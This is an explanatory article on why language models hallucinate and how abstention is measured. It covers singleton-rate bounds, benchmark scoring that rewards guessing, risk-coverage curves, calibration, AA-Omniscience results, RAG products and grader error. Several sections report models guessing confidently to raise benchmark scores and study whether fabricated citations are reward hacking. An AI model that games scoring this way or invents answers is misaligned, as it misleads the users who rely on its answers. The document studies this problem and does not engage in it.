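For facts with no pattern behind them, the theorem implies an approximate minimum error rate that one could estimate from the training data. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. A calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the singleton rate. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

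The argument concerns facts that models have never seen, not facts they saw once and forgot, and it uses the singletons to estimate how many unseen facts there are. Suppose the training data holds 1,000 statements of birthdays, 800 about people who come up repeatedly and 200 about people who come up once. Since so many people appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all. A method that goes back to Alan Turing puts the chance that the next statement would be about one of these unseen people at 200/1,000, or 20%. A calibrated model gives dates for them about as often as the training source does, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

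The supplement to the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves that no training method can avoid this. The answer to an unseen question is unrelated to anything in the training data, so it can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training, when the model can no longer adapt to it. The supplement also describes a calibrated model that memorizes every fact it has seen, including singletons. Its error rate is still close to the singleton rate, because it guesses about facts it has not seen.

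"At least 20%" is an approximation. With *N* training examples, the full result holds with at least 99% probability and reads:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion training examples, but only about 8% with a million. The result is therefore informative for the very large collections of text that developers use. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) also cites experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

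The proof's assumptions are strict. The training data contains no errors. Each question has one correct answer, written in one way, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. The correct answers are random and unrelated to each other. Users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training data, which the researchers call unrealistic. They expect higher error rates when this assumption or the assumption of error-free data fails, which is plausible but isn't part of the proof. The assumption of random answers can fail in a way that helps the model, because many real facts are partly predictable. For example, a person's first name and country help predict when they were born.

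Singletons also can't account for every hallucination. Book and article titles usually appear in many places, such as publishers' sites, CVs and reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low, yet language models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be worse than a plain database at storing such facts. They give the same explanation for miscounted letters. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one. Other causes they list include problems that are too hard to compute, questions unlike those in the training data, and errors in that data.

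### Why a guess beats an abstention on most tests

Training after pretraining reduces hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist partly because of how developers measure progress. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, a guess has an expected score of *p* and an abstention scores 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above 0. A randomly guessed birthday is right once in 365 times, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know".

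The researchers checked ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with some faults, such as hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. An invented answer may therefore score higher than "I don't know".

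### The break-even rule

An error penalty changes the calculation. Let a right answer gain 1 point, an abstention score 0 and a wrong answer lose *L* points. The expected score from answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), so answering is better than abstaining when

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0, or equivalently *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Error penalty *L* | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
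| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

At *L* = 3, for example, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. The same rule applies to the earlier comparison of time saved and time wasted, where *L* is the time a wrong answer wastes divided by the time a right one saves.

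Chow, who designed the cheque reader, derived the general form of the rule. If an error, a rejection and a correct reading have losses *e*, *r* and *c*, the machine should answer when *p* > (*e* − *r*)/(*e* − *c*). With *e* = *L*, *r* = 0 and *c* = −1 (negative because a right answer is a gain), the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*).

Researchers write the same rule on different scales. Kalai and colleagues often score errors as 0 and award *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) points for abstaining, where *L* is the equivalent penalty for an error, so awarding 0.75 for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty of 3. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* scores a right answer as 1 − τ and a wrong one as −τ, where τ is the target, so a target of 85% gives scores of 0.15 and −0.85. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) converts a target *p* into a penalty of *p*/(1 − *p*).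 The 2025 preprint has the same formula but misprints the penalty for a 75% target as 2 instead of 3 (0.75/0.25).

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They designed it to grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and wrote that an ideal model would not attempt questions it wasn't confident about. But developers often quote only accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to compare two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, first with the question alone and then with an instruction under which wrong answers carried no penalty.

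| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the bare questions, o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08 of a point. OpenAI published a similar comparison in September 2025, in which its newer model answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, against 24% and 75% for o4-mini.

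The bottom half of the table shows that GPT-5-mini chose its abstentions fairly well. When it had to guess, it answered about another 62% of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by only about 6 percentage points. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was therefore correct, compared with 43% of those it gave when it could abstain. Its accuracy also rose above o4-mini's, which suggests that it had seemed less knowledgeable only because it abstained. But it had still answered too often to be dependable. At 36.8% coverage, its selective risk was 57%, and at a penalty of 1 it would have scored below a system that never answered.

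### Evaluations that state their penalties

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, and some national exams do it. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, and doing this in the leading benchmarks instead of adding another hallucination test. They want the penalty stated because the right one depends on the use. For example, a made-up weight limit for a lift does more damage than a made-up expansion of an acronym. When the penalty is hidden, no single model can be best at every value of it unless it is always right. Stating the penalty lets the same model guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

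To test the effect on incentives, the researchers put the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. They then added a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and compared the two answers. The system released the first answer if the two agreed and abstained otherwise. In the first round, the questions did not mention scoring. The error rates below are calculated from the published scores and are accurate to within about a percentage point.

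| | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude, but it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models.

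In the second round, each question stated the scoring, with penalties equivalent to 0, 1, 3 and 9. This time the check improved every model's score at penalties of 1, 3 and 9. At a penalty of 1, for instance, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. Abstaining is pointless at a penalty of 0, so there the researchers replaced the consistency check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. This also improved every model's score, but only by one or two points.

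When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 to the first-round answers after the fact, the check again won for all four models, so a penalty can favour the check even when the models are not told about it. Stating the penalty also changed the models' own behaviour. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the penalty was hidden and 0.18 when it was in the prompt, and Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5, which had declined about a third of the bare questions, gained nine points of accuracy when told to guess. A conventional leaderboard would have treated the questions it declined as ones it could not answer.

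The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them. Their negative scores mean that more than a quarter of the answers they gave were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at a penalty of 9, even though the prompt had stated the penalty.

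This demonstration used one set of trivia questions, default settings and a single language model, GPT-4.1, as grader. The researchers did not intend it to rank the four models. The exact version of one model is uncertain, because the paper lists GPT-5 but a copy of the guide to its code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2. Kalai and colleagues accept that the usual format, which does not state a penalty for wrong answers, is closer to real life, since users rarely tell an assistant how sure it must be. In a product, the operator would have to state the penalty on users' behalf.

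### Do leaderboards cause the guessing?

Mathematically, guessing is the best policy for a test-taker who wants the highest score under ordinary grading. This can explain why real models guess, but only if developers train or select them for those scores. Kalai and colleagues say this happens throughout development, which is plausible given how prominently companies advertise benchmark results. But the researchers did not compare otherwise identical models trained under different scoring, so the size of the effect is unknown. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

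Some released models are evidence against the strong claim that benchmarks alone explain why models guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and was less accurate than its predecessor. Anthropic released a Claude model that declined a third of the same questions, while Grok 4 declined hardly any. These companies all faced the same leaderboards, so developers can evidently choose to release a more cautious model. Their priorities are therefore part of the explanation, along with the shared benchmarks.

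Confident answers may also come from the training signal. Many developers adjust their models using human ratings of pairs of answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one. A reward model, which is trained to imitate those ratings, learns the same preference. Language models used as graders also tend to favour long answers, even ones that contain errors. These preferences are consistent with the account because they also encourage guessing, but changing the scoring of SWE-bench or GPQA would not remove them.

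Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate incentive from inability. He says Kalai and colleagues do not do this empirically. He preregistered his predictions and put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve openly available versions of language models from different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points.

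These results look like strong evidence for the incentive theory, but a more specific prediction failed. Naboulsi predicted that if training rewards fabrication, the increase would be concentrated where the incentive to fabricate is strongest. It was not, even after he added three more models to give the test more power. He concludes that the rewards may be responsible, but that training to follow instructions could explain the same pattern, since a model trained this way will supply citations when asked. His study did not vary the reward during training, so the role of leaderboards also remains open. The low rate of invented references in base models does not contradict the theorem about pretraining, which concerns false statements of every kind.

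The evidence suggests that ordinary grading rewards guessing and gives developers a reason to skip safeguards that reduce errors. It is still unclear how much of today's hallucination would disappear if grading changed.

### Do models act on a stated penalty?

The proposal to state penalties also assumes that models can respond to them sensibly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that the break-even rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that it knows its chance of being right. A model could also know that chance and fail to compare it with the threshold.

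In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested both possibilities on twelve versions of four small open models, using the wording proposed by Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 75%, equivalent to a penalty of 3, all twelve scored below a system that always abstains. Adding one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have produced many more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the offer of an alternative reply rather than to the threshold.

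Moon then ran a test in which the models did not have to estimate their own accuracy. He gave each model a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct, and the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the scoring rule's threshold for answering and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Poor knowledge of their own accuracy was therefore only part of the problem for these models, which also failed to compare two numbers in the prompt.

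The main models in Moon's study had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They are far less capable than the four models in the *Nature* experiment, which did abstain more as the stakes rose. Results from other studies of stated penalties are mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) put the scoring rule in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question, and changed only the size of the penalty. According to Moon, abstention stayed nearly flat. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models about penalties of up to 100 points. At the largest penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Moon counts this paper among the studies in which abstention responded only partly. He also cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a confidence threshold of just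 10%. Training a single model to follow whatever threshold it is given has also proved difficult.

An evaluation with stated penalties can therefore mislead if it reports only how often a model abstains. In Moon's test, a line about the format of the reply raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%, which could be mistaken for prudence. Moon recommends also reporting whether the decisions change with the threshold and which questions the model answers. Some models in his study declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which is inconsistent. Applying the threshold outside the model prevents this, because raising the cut-off on a fixed confidence score can't let more answers through. But it doesn't ensure a good evaluation score. When Moon adjusted the confidence scores on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the external rule did worse at the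 75% threshold than the simple instruction to answer or abstain.

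## How is the quality of selected answers measured?

A single threshold gives one value for coverage and one for selective risk. The operator can move the threshold, so a fair comparison of two systems includes every threshold. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls.

### Building the curve from ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and the answers are ranked by confidence score, with rank 1 the highest. A tester grades them and finds that the answers at ranks 5, 7, 9 and 10 are wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold releases the answers one at a time, starting with rank 1.

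| Rank | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | all right | 10% to 40% | 0% |
| 5 | wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 8 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

At 100% coverage, the selective risk is the same for every scorer. At lower coverage, it depends on how well the score orders the answers. The risk rises with each wrong answer released and falls with each right one, so releasing more answers sometimes lowers it. Here an operator who would accept 29% risk at 70% coverage should go on to 80%, where the risk is 25%. With thousands of questions, the steps in the curve become much smaller, but the left end stays jagged because it is calculated from few answers.

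### The area under the curve

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it, where lower is better. Luo and colleagues calculate it as the mean of the selective risks after each answer:

area = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *n*

*R*ᵢ is the share of the *i* most confident answers that are wrong. In the example, the ten risks are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.200, 0.167, 0.286, 0.250, 0.333 and 0.400, and their mean is 0.164.

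A perfect ranking would put the four errors at ranks 7 to 10, for an area of 0.113. This is above zero because a system that answers more than 60% of these questions must get some wrong. If the score ordered the answers randomly, the expected risk would be 40% at every coverage, so the expected area would be 0.40. The area in the example is therefore much closer to that of a perfect ranking than to that of a random one.

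Errors near the top of the ranking add far more to the area than errors near the bottom. A wrong answer at rank 1 raises all ten risks and adds 0.293, while one at rank 10 raises only the last risk and adds 0.010. This weighting suits a safeguard because errors with very high scores get through even after the operator raises the threshold.

The area also depends on the model's accuracy, so it can mislead when comparing systems that use different models. A model that gets 90% of questions right and scores its answers at random has an expected area of 0.10. This is better than the 0.164 in the example, even though the model's confidence score is worthless. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the area of a perfect ranking to judge the confidence score by itself. In the example, the difference is 0.164 − 0.113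 = 0.051.

### What a deployer reads from the curve

The area under the curve averages over every threshold, but a product usually runs at one, so a deployer needs to measure performance at that threshold. If the harm from wrong answers limits the acceptable error rate, the useful measure is the highest coverage the system can reach at that error rate. If staff can handle only 30% of the questions, the system has to answer the other 70%, and the useful measure is its error rate at 70% coverage.

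Two systems with nearly the same area can differ greatly on both readings. In the table, each system answers ten questions and gets four wrong.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the errors | 3, 8, 9, 10 | 5, 6, 7, 10 |
| Area under the curve | 0.208 | 0.207 |
| Highest coverage with no errors | 20% | 40% |
| Highest coverage with at most 15% risk | 70% | 40% |
| Selective risk at 40% coverage | 25% | 0% |
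| Selective risk at 70% coverage | 14% | 43% |

System A makes one confident mistake and then very few until the end. System B gets its first four answers right and the next three wrong. A deployer that cannot tolerate errors should choose B, and one that needs to answer most questions should choose A, but the areas under the systems' curves don't show this difference.

A model with a better area may still have no usable operating point. Luo and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several ways and tested it on questions that require combining facts from different passages. Training that rewarded a good ranking gave an area of 0.44, a clear improvement on the 0.56 from training that rewarded only right answers. But when the better version answered only the 10% of questions it was most confident about, it was still wrong 34% of the time, so a deployer with an error limit of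 even 30% could not use it for these questions.

They also tested the models on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, with a target of 75% accuracy among released answers. Without a selector, the trained versions got between 57% and 59% right. The researchers chose each threshold on 1,272 questions and applied it to 1,273 others. The version trained for ranking reached 78.9% accuracy on the second set, but it answered only 3.0% of the questions. A version trained for calibrated confidence answered 1.4%, and its accuracy was 72.2%, below the target.

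Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that training for ranking gives better control over errors. However, the percentages work out to only about 38 answers for one version and 18 for the other, and 13 of those 18 were right. One more right answer would have put the second version above the target. A report of selective risk should therefore give the number of released answers, or a confidence interval, along with the percentage.

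A deployer also needs to know whether a threshold chosen on one set of questions will give the target error rate on another. Phillips and colleagues measure this with target calibration error. They set targets between 5% and 30%, choose a threshold for each on a calibration set, and average the gap between the target and the selective risk on new questions. If the target is 10% and the selective risk is 16%, the gap is six points. The measure treats gaps above and below the target the same, so a deployer should check whether a system's error rate is too high or too low.

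### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Selective answering depends on the model's accuracy, how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, and whether that score is calibrated. A developer can improve any one of these without changing the others.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means every right answer outranks every wrong one, and random scores would give 0.5. In the first example of ten answers, the six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875.

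Systems A and B have almost identical areas under the risk-coverage curve, but their AUROCs are 0.83 and 0.75. AUROC gives every misordered pair the same weight wherever it falls in the ranking, while the area under the risk-coverage curve penalises mistakes at the top more heavily. A deployer with a strict error limit who relies on AUROC can therefore overlook the failures that matter most.

Phillips and colleagues found such a failure in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One of their scores measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Although this score had a high AUROC of 0.844 for Qwen3 4B on trivia questions, a substantial share of the model's answers, some right and some wrong, tied at the best possible score. No threshold can separate answers with the same score, so the operator has to release all of them or none. For Ministral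 8B on biomedical questions, scores of this family could not bring selective risk down to 15% at any worthwhile coverage, a limit the researchers call a "risk floor".

Calibration is a separate property, which researchers usually measure by expected calibration error. They group the answers into bands by confidence, compare each band's average confidence with its share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Zero is the best value. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) show how little we can learn about selection from this measure. They imagine a model that gets half its answers right, with different confidence scores attached.

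| Confidence score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 for right answers, 0.25 for wrong ones | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.5 |

The score in the last row is perfectly calibrated, because answers marked 50% are right 50% of the time, but it cannot help a selector choose between them. The score in the middle row is the worst calibrated of the three, yet a threshold of 0.5 separates all the right answers from the wrong ones.

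Good calibration and good ranking can also diverge in real models. On the multi-passage questions, Luo and colleagues got a calibration error of 0.05 from training for calibration and 0.24 from training for ranking, but the version trained for ranking had the better area (0.44 against 0.51, where lower is better). To rule out accuracy as the explanation, they then looked only at questions that all the differently trained versions got right or all got wrong. The version trained for ranking gave an average confidence of 0.89 to right answers and 0.52 to wrong ones. The version trained for calibration gave 0.45 and 0.39, a much smaller gap in which to set a threshold.

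Developers can also correct calibration without changing the ranking. Temperature scaling, a standard method, stretches or compresses all the confidence scores with one formula that preserves their order. When Luo and colleagues applied it to the version trained only for right answers, the scores on MedQA narrowed to a range of 0.38 to 0.62. The risk-coverage curve did not change, and the model still could not reach 75% accuracy at any threshold.

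Accuracy can also improve without the selector improving. Suppose a developer replaces a model that is right 60% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time, but both assign 99% confidence to every answer. Users get fewer errors, but the selector remains useless because right and wrong answers have the same confidence.

An operator who has a calibration set can choose a threshold by testing values on it, and then only the ranking of the scores matters. Calibration matters when too few questions have been graded to do that, or when the limit changes from one use to the next. For example, an operator who uses the score in the middle row of the table and sets a threshold of 0.9 because the task demands 90% certainty will release no answers, even though every answer scored 0.75 is right.

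### Utility at a given penalty

Coverage and selective risk pull in opposite directions, so a comparison at a single operating point may still leave two numbers to weigh. The break-even threshold τ, the chance of being right at which answering and abstaining are equally good, combines them. If a right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, the average score per question is

utility = coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ)

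The formula follows from adding up the scores of the released answers. A share (1 − risk) of them are correct and score 1 − τ each, the rest are wrong and score −τ each, and the terms that multiply risk by τ cancel. Utility is positive only if selective risk is below 1 − τ, and a system that always abstains scores 0.

In the first example, setting τ to 0.75 corresponds to an error penalty of 3. Releasing the top four answers gives 0.4 × (1 − 0 − 0.75), or 0.10. Releasing eight, two of which are wrong, gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.75), or zero, the same score as answering no questions. Releasing all ten gives −0.15.

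The choice of penalty can also change which of two systems ranks higher. With τ at 0.5, System A has a utility of 0.25 at its best threshold and System B has 0.20. With τ at 0.75, A falls to 0.075 and B to 0.10.

Published utilities depend on where the scale puts zero. Subramani and colleagues use a scale that also gives credit for withholding a wrong answer, then divide by the score of a perfect selector. On that scale, the confidence score in the middle row of the calibration table gets 0.9 out of 1 for a task that demands 90% certainty, even though the system never answers. The scale makes sense for comparing confidence scores for the same model, but a deployer could easily misread the 0.9 as a sign of a useful product.

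### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs one of the few prominent tests that penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design. An automated system wrote 6,000 difficult questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. The models answer without web search or documents. The prompt tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if they are confident.

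Another language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions. The error penalty is therefore 1, and partial answers and abstentions count as zero. When the test launched, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

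The test gives each model one prompt and leaves the decision to abstain to the model, so it yields a single point per model on the risk-coverage plane, not a curve. It measures how readily a model abstains by default under that prompt. A deployer who added a scorer and a selector might get a very different result from the same model.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It divides the wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct:

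hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it abstains on, whereas selective risk is the share of wrong answers among only the questions it answers. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (Artificial Analysis, April 2026) gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The model therefore gave wrong answers to 37% of all questions, which is 86% of the 43% it failed to answer correctly. If no answers were partially correct, it abstained on the remaining 6%, so its selective risk was 37/94, or about 39%.

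The next table shows the same calculation for other models. The "wrong" and "selective risk" columns come from the published scores and again exclude partial answers. The last two rows use a later version of the test, so they are comparable only with each other.

| | Right | Wrong | "Hallucination rate" | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
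| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (version 1.1) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (version 1.1) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.5, but the answers it gives are more likely to be wrong. Its rate is low because it declines most of the questions it cannot answer correctly, yet it can answer so few correctly that its wrong answers still outnumber its right ones. The hallucination rate measures how a model behaves on questions beyond its knowledge, which selective risk does not, but it gives little indication of how far to trust an answer the model provides.

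A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is useful either. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, has the lowest rate, 1%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for the original questions. Such a small model stores few specialist facts, so it must have declined nearly every question.

Current results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than on the earlier version. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Carbon's is about 59%, inferred from its net score and hallucination rate. Carbon leads because it gives about a fifth as many wrong answers as Fable. Fable would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point.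 With a penalty of 3 points, Carbon would average about 0.45 points per question and Fable roughly zero.

These results are much better than those of 2025, when the best model got nearly as many answers wrong as right. A selective risk of 7% on questions chosen for their difficulty, with no documents to consult, also suggests that a model can now abstain well when given a simple instruction. But Carbon's competitors did not all improve in the same way, and the most accurate model still gets about one in four of its answers wrong.

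The company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, treats abstention differently. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a model can earn up to 10 of the index's 100 points for accuracy on the 3,000 questions of version 1.1, and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate. A program that declined every question would get no points for accuracy but all 5 for its hallucination rate. A model with GPT-5.5's April results would get 6.4 points from the two combined. On the net score, which directly subtracts points for each error, the program that declined every question would get 0 and GPT-5.5 about 20.

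### Retrieval products with gaps in their documents

Many companies connect a language model to a search over their own documents, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and expect it to answer from those documents or say that it can't. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tests three such products, from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, so they were judging their own employer's product, but they published their full records so that others could check the test.

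The researchers gave each product the same 1,000 documents and asked it 1,000 short factual questions three times. Each document was supposed to contain the answer to one question. A check showed that 18 did not, and the researchers kept these gaps to test whether a product would answer without support. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4, so a product breaks even when 80% of its answers are right. The researchers applied the scoring afterwards and did not mention it to the products.

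| | Coverage | Selective risk | Gap questions answered | Score at a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96.7% | 2.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Google (Gemini) | 99.8% | 3.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 88.9% | 2.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

The products were about equally reliable when they answered, but they differed in how often they answered when the documents lacked the needed information. Gemini answered 53 of the 54 gap trials (18 questions, each asked three times), OpenAI's product answered 12, and CustomGPT.ai's answered 9. The study is large enough to distinguish Gemini from the other two products, but has too few questions to show whether those two differ from each other.

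CustomGPT.ai declined 289 times on questions that the documents did answer, mostly because its search had found nothing to cite. These extra abstentions gave it no advantage over OpenAI's product, which had both higher coverage and lower selective risk. The products were tested under slightly different conditions, because the other two received a prompt telling them to decline when the documents had no answer. CustomGPT.ai declined most often even though it did not receive this prompt.

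The scores depend on Do Rosario and colleagues' unusual decision to count every answer to a gap question as wrong, even if it was true, because the product had drawn it from the model's training and not from the documents. Of Gemini's 53 answers to gap questions, 33 were correct. At a penalty of 9, Gemini ranks last of the three in the published results, with 0.588 against 0.645 for CustomGPT.ai. If true answers to gap questions counted as right, Gemini would move ahead of CustomGPT.ai, with about 0.70 against 0.67. At a penalty of 1, the same change would move Gemini from second place to first.

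The better rule depends on what users are promised. A law firm that wants answers only from its own contracts should count an unsupported answer as a failure even if it is true, because the model can't answer correctly from memory when the facts exist only in the firm's files. For a public information service, a true answer helps the user wherever it came from. The researchers expect Gemini's behavior to lead to fabrications on private documents. This is plausible, but their questions could not test it because they all concerned public facts.

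### How grading errors distort the results

Every measure so far depends on each answer being correctly marked as right or wrong. Grading thousands of free-text answers by hand is too expensive, so testers use a program, which makes mistakes.

The simplest program accepts an answer only if it exactly matches the expected text, so it rejects valid answers that are written differently. For example, one AA-Omniscience question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the expected answer is "24.8". Exact matching would reject "24.8 million Btu per short ton", which is the same answer with its unit. Looser rules risk accepting wrong answers, since a program that looks for "24.8" anywhere in the text would accept "more than 24.8".

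Most current tests use a language model as the grader because it can judge meaning. However, it tends to favor long answers, which may lead it to pass a fluent answer that is wrong. It may also make the same factual errors as the model it is grading. Jackson and colleagues compared four graders with human markers and chose a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the markers best. Their grading scheme accepts "24.8" for the coke question, rejects "28.0", and treats "25" as partially correct. Whether a partially correct answer should count as an error depends on the product as much as on the grader, since a rounded figure may be fine for a student but useless to an engineer.

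Grading errors distort the measured selective risk more when the error target is low. Suppose a system releases 1,000 answers and exactly meets a 2% target, so 20 are wrong. The grader misjudges 2% of both right and wrong answers. On average, it catches 19.6 of the 20 errors and also marks 19.6 of the 980 right answers as wrong. The measured selective risk is therefore 3.9%, nearly double the true rate, and half of the reported errors are actually right answers. With this grader, only a system that made no errors would have a measured risk of 2%. The same grader would barely change the result for a system with a true error rate of 30%, whose measured rate would be 30.8%.

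If the grader's only mistakes are to pass wrong answers, the system looks safer than it is. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 answers are wrong and the grader passes 20 of them. It has misjudged only 2% of the answers, but the measured risk is 2% when the true risk is 4%. The operator would release the product believing it met the target.

A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. If *a* is the share of wrong answers that the grader passes and *b* is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

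true risk = (measured risk − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

With a measured risk of 3.9% and both error rates at 2%, the correction gives the true risk of 2%. But if the grader rejects only 1% of right answers, the true risk is about 3%. The correction is therefore only as accurate as the estimates of *a* and *b*, and estimating them to within a fraction of a percentage point requires marking many answers by hand. With a strict target, it may be simpler for people to check every answer the grader marks wrong and a random sample of those it passes.

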